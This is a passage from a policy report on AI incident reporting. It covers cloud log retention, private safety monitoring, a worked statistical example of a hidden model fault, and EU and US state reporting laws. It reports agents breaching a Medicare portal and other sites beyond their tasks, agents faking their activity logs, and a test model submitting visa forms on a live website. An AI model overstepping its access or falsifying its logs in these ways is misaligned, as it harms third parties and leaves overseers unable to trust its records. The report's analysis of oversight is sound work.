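People outside the companies know even less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The subjects developers disclosed least about included how people use the models after release and what effects this use has.

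Still, a hosted model leaves better records than cement or aircraft did. Halliburton could not inspect each barrel of foamed cement on its way down the well, and Boeing could not replay every 737 MAX flight to see how pilots had reacted. A company hosting a model with full logging can search every request customers made in the past month and run the same inputs again. If the companies in the earlier cases had been able to do this, some of the warnings would have been much easier to find.

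A month is a short time to keep logs, though. OpenAI took longer than a month to document the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took longer than a month to find its earliest intrusion, although both had only their own test runs to search. If the agents had belonged to customers whose logs expired after 30 days, the evidence would probably have been deleted before anyone looked for it, unless the software had already flagged it.

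The companies also keep most of these logs to catch abuse. Google says it does so for the "sole purpose of monitoring for abuse", and AWS describes its stored traffic in similar terms. Abuse would presumably include an agent breaking into a hospital, but not a model occasionally misreading a table, whose output a classifier would treat like any other harmless text. The purpose is widening, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to describe agents that misbehave on their own as something to monitor for, but neither has promised to look for ordinary mistakes.

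### The case for keeping the records apart

Customers have good reasons to keep prompts away from the developer. A bank's prompts may contain its clients' finances, and a law firm's may contain privileged advice. Those clients agreed to deal with the bank or the law firm and may never have heard of Anthropic. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what more than 100 organisations told Anthropic about its 30-day rule. They have to notify all their customers and change contracts each time a new company holds their data. Many also work under rules about who may see certain information, such as drug-safety reports, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff.

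Microsoft shared these worries. It restricted its own employees from using Fable 5 while selling the model to customers, according to the Free Press Journal, which cited The Verge. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that once prompts left AWS for Anthropic, Bedrock offered little that customers could not get from Anthropic directly. Microsoft also had no European data zone for Claude. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said his client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Anthropic's models through Microsoft's platform. The post is anonymous and concerns only one bank, so it is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Anthropic says it heard from banks generally.

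A single store of everyone's prompts would also attract attackers. A bank deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its records could reasonably consider what OpenAI's agents did on the company's research network.

In response to the objections, AWS stopped sharing Fable data, and both developers announced systems meant to look for patterns without their staff reading anything. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software analyses it and sends any warnings to the customer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing gives the customer the full alert but gives OpenAI only its category and severity. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that outsiders could not yet check this claim. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper on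 the system.

These systems should be better than zero retention at catching a stolen password or an employee's misuse, because the customer's security staff know who should be doing what. They are less useful for finding a fault in the model itself. Each customer sees only its own alerts and cannot tell whether others had the same ones, much as each hospital with a Therac-25 knew only about its own patients. The developer might see the same category of alert at several customers, but would need one of them to share the content to find out whether the cause was the same. Both companies allow customers to share it but do not require them to.

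### A hypothetical fault at five customers

In an invented example, five companies use the same model to copy invoices into their accounts. Three get it through AWS and two through Google Cloud. Very occasionally, the model drops the minus sign from a refund and records it as a charge.

Each company already finds about two such mistakes a month from ordinary causes, such as bad scans. The model's fault adds two more, making four. If mistakes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of finding four or more in a month when the average is two is:

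1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3) ≈ 0.14

That is about one month in seven, so an accountant who found four would have little reason to suspect the model. Somebody who could add the companies' figures together would get a very different result from the same calculation.

| Whose mistakes | Usual number in a month | Number with the fault | Chance of at least that many without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
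| One company | 2 | 4 | 1 in 7 |
| Both on Google Cloud | 4 | 8 | 1 in 20 |
| All three on AWS | 6 | 12 | 1 in 50 |
| All five | 10 | 20 | 1 in 290 |

Nobody in the example has the information in the last row. If the clouds keep no logs for the model, neither has any records to add up. If the model is Claude Fable, AWS has a month of traffic from three of the companies and Google has a month from the other two, but their software looks for abuse, and a refund with the wrong sign does not look like abuse. An engineer at either cloud could find the mistakes by comparing the invoices with the outputs, but only if somebody had said what to look for and the cloud had decided that its terms allowed the search.

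The best clue to the fault's cause is that it occurs on both clouds. A fault that occurred only on AWS might come from the way AWS runs the model, but one that also occurs on Google Cloud probably comes from the model itself. Only someone with reports from both clouds could draw that conclusion. The developer is the obvious candidate, but it cannot search AWS's logs and may not be able to search Google's.

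The developer might not need either cloud's logs, because one good report could be more useful than both sets. If a company sent it an invoice on which the model had dropped a minus sign, the developer could run the invoice through the model thousands of times and count how often the error recurred. The company would need to have kept the invoice and the output, and Anthropic advises customers on Microsoft's platform to keep their own logs for at least 30 days.

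The companies could also learn of one another's errors if their accountants happened to talk. Or all five might use the same accounting software, whose maker built the model into its product and bought it from both clouds. The maker's support desk could then notice the pattern in their complaints before the developer or either cloud did. But the companies would have to complain first, and one that finds four wrong refunds where it expects two will probably just correct them.

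## AI reporting laws: who must tell whom about an incident

The five companies with the faulty invoices had no legal duty to tell anyone about the missing minus signs. As of the end of 2026, laws on AI incidents mostly cover deaths, injuries and very large losses, and nearly all these laws require only the developer to report. The European Union has also passed a requirement for customers to report, but has postponed it.

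### The European Union

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-6 Astra, from a system, which is a product built on a model. Under the Act, the company that makes either one is its provider. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

| Article | Who must tell | Whom | What | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Companies building it into their systems | What the model can and cannot do, kept up to date | Yes |
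| 55 | Developer of one of the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents and possible remedies, without undue delay | Yes |
| 25 | Suppliers of parts or services for a high-risk system | The system's provider | The information and technical access it needs | Postponed |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's provider, then its sellers and the authorities | Serious incidents, immediately | Postponed |
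| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | The national authority where the incident happened | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Not in practice |

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is delayed too.

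Article 26 would do the most to reduce structural secrecy. A deployer would have to report a serious incident to the company that made the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Cloud providers usually keep their logs for 30 days. But these duties only help if deployers know about them, and many of the American hospitals that failed to report infections from duodenoscopes did not know they were required to.

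Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes it, becomes the provider and takes on the duty to report. The original maker must still give the new provider the information it needs.

Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 relies on this definition, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote it for systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models.

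The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets more specific deadlines. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, signatories must report an incident to the AI Office within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it involves a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days if it causes a death and 15 days if it causes other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of its resolution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

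### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

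- death or injury after somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

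If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after legislators had aligned some key definitions with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act lists the same four kinds of incident (*Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if life is at risk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme (National Law Review, *New York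 RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, with the same deadlines. Developers will report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The bill's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, uses the same threshold for a catastrophic risk, 50 people or $1 billion. Illinois adds independent audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that developers must send a redacted copy of each audit report to both authorities.

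### Federal rules and voluntary channels

No federal law requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by a model. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes what older laws cover. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information.

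The White House has relied on voluntary agreement instead. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* counts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, among the administration's voluntary safeguards. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which concern how a company checks itself.

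In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after a practice copy of the form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put an official in charge of designing a way to do so. The bills are still before Congress, so no reporting statute backs this requirement.

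Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, unauthorised access to their models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear exactly how the companies use the agreement. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues for "timely notification of actionable information" to the right people.

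### A test case

Suppose a developer gives an agent a research task in an internal test. The agent gets past the access controls on another organisation's website and reads non-public files, much as OpenAI's agent did at Australia's Medicare portal. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. The developer finds out weeks later.

| Rule | Must the developer report it? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
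| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the breach counts as serious | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | – | – |
| California SB 53 | No, unless the agent also deceived the developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, with the same exception | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Probably not | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
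| US stock market rules | Only if it is listed and thinks the incident matters to investors | Investors | 4 business days |
| US state data-breach laws | Only if the files hold certain personal information and the law puts the duty on it | The people affected, sometimes regulators | Varies |
| White House task force | Yes, but by request rather than statute | Federal officials | "Immediately" |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary | Other members | None |

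It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act requires developers to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified EU authorities about that attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This suggests that OpenAI thought the Act covered such incidents or preferred not to risk a violation. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that an agent running on an unreleased model falls outside the rules.

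The answer is clearer in California, because the Hugging Face attack was much more serious than the test case and still did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The clause on deception comes closest to covering the attack, since the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local describes the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, but the text excludes only deception in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The clause also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk, which was probably the harder condition to meet.

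No rule in the table requires the developer to tell the website's owner, which most needs to know, solely because an agent got in. The owner may have duties of its own, but only once it finds the intrusion or hears about it from the developer. In the EU, for example, it would then generally have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator if the files held personal data.

Deadlines that start at discovery also do nothing about records that nobody reads. If California's 15 days had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia, but the law would still have allowed the 54 days that passed before OpenAI documented the breach.

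### Companies that no rule reaches

SB 53 requires those who train models to report incidents involving their own models, so a cloud provider has no duty under the law to report incidents involving a model it only hosts. Google must report a critical incident involving Gemini, but not one involving Claude on Google Cloud. If a customer's agent had read the files in the test case, the cloud provider might hold the only logs and still have no duty under SB 53 to report the incident. Article 25 could eventually require a cloud provider to share information about a high-risk system, but with that system's provider rather than the public authorities.

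The state laws do not cover evaluation contractors either. Irregular did not train the models it tested, so SB 53 would not have required it to report the incidents even if they had been serious enough. California's legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Contractors' staff can still report confidentially through the state's portal, which is open to the public according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review anyone else's.

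Some proposals would require outside evaluators to report risks. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would give registered evaluators 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce. The draft would also override some state reporting laws. A firm hired to build a test environment might not count as an evaluator under such a law.

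No rule described here requires a developer to warn its other customers after an incident. The closest is Article 53, which requires developers to keep their documentation up to date and so might require them to add a newly discovered limitation. But the documentation goes only to companies building the model into their own systems, and they could easily miss a line in a revised document. The rules do more to help information reach developers. Signatories of the EU code must tell deployers and users how to report incidents, and SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them. Under these rules, Deepa Gupta could have sent her complaint about Bing to OpenAI, if she had known that it might be involved.

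The rules also barely cover models that people download and run themselves. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below its size threshold.

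### Arguments over wider reporting

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes wording that covers conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover the test case almost exactly. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, CalMatters, 2026).

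In November he published recommendations for wider reporting and independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says they would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and have developers work with cloud providers on shutting models down. In Congress, the FRONTIER bill would make any loss of control of a model reportable, even if it caused no harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Australia's government has agreed to consider mandatory reporting, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. None of these proposals is law yet.

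GovAI would go further and include near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts as incidents. The objection about trivial reports is strongest here, because almost any failed attempt by an agent to open something it shouldn't could count as a near miss. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained such an attempt, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and an emergency office would be in the same position as NASA's managers with their unread paperwork. A spokesperson for California's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI's narrower wording would reduce the number of reports, though its "could" also leaves room for argument.

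Security is a better reason to keep incident reports private than to avoid making them. An account of how an agent got into a website could help the next intruder until the owner fixes the vulnerability. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined figures each year. Other developers may learn very little from these figures, whereas under the FDA's system a hospital could at least search individual reports about a device.

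Companies also worry about confidentiality and blame. A developer may give an evaluator less access if the evaluator must report its findings, and lawyers may discourage staff from writing down early suspicions that a regulator could later use. GovAI suggests testing a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases and rules on which records developers must preserve, because even a candid report could be incomplete if records are missing.

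These objections are much weaker against a duty to tell the organisation whose system an agent entered. That organisation would receive reports only about its own systems, so it would not be overwhelmed by them, and it needs the technical details to fix the weakness. The developer could describe what the agent did without revealing how it trained the model. A duty to warn every customer is harder to design, because some customers might exploit a weakness before the developer repaired it. That risk is a good reason to delay a warning about how to make a model attack websites, but not a warning that a model drops minus signs from invoices.
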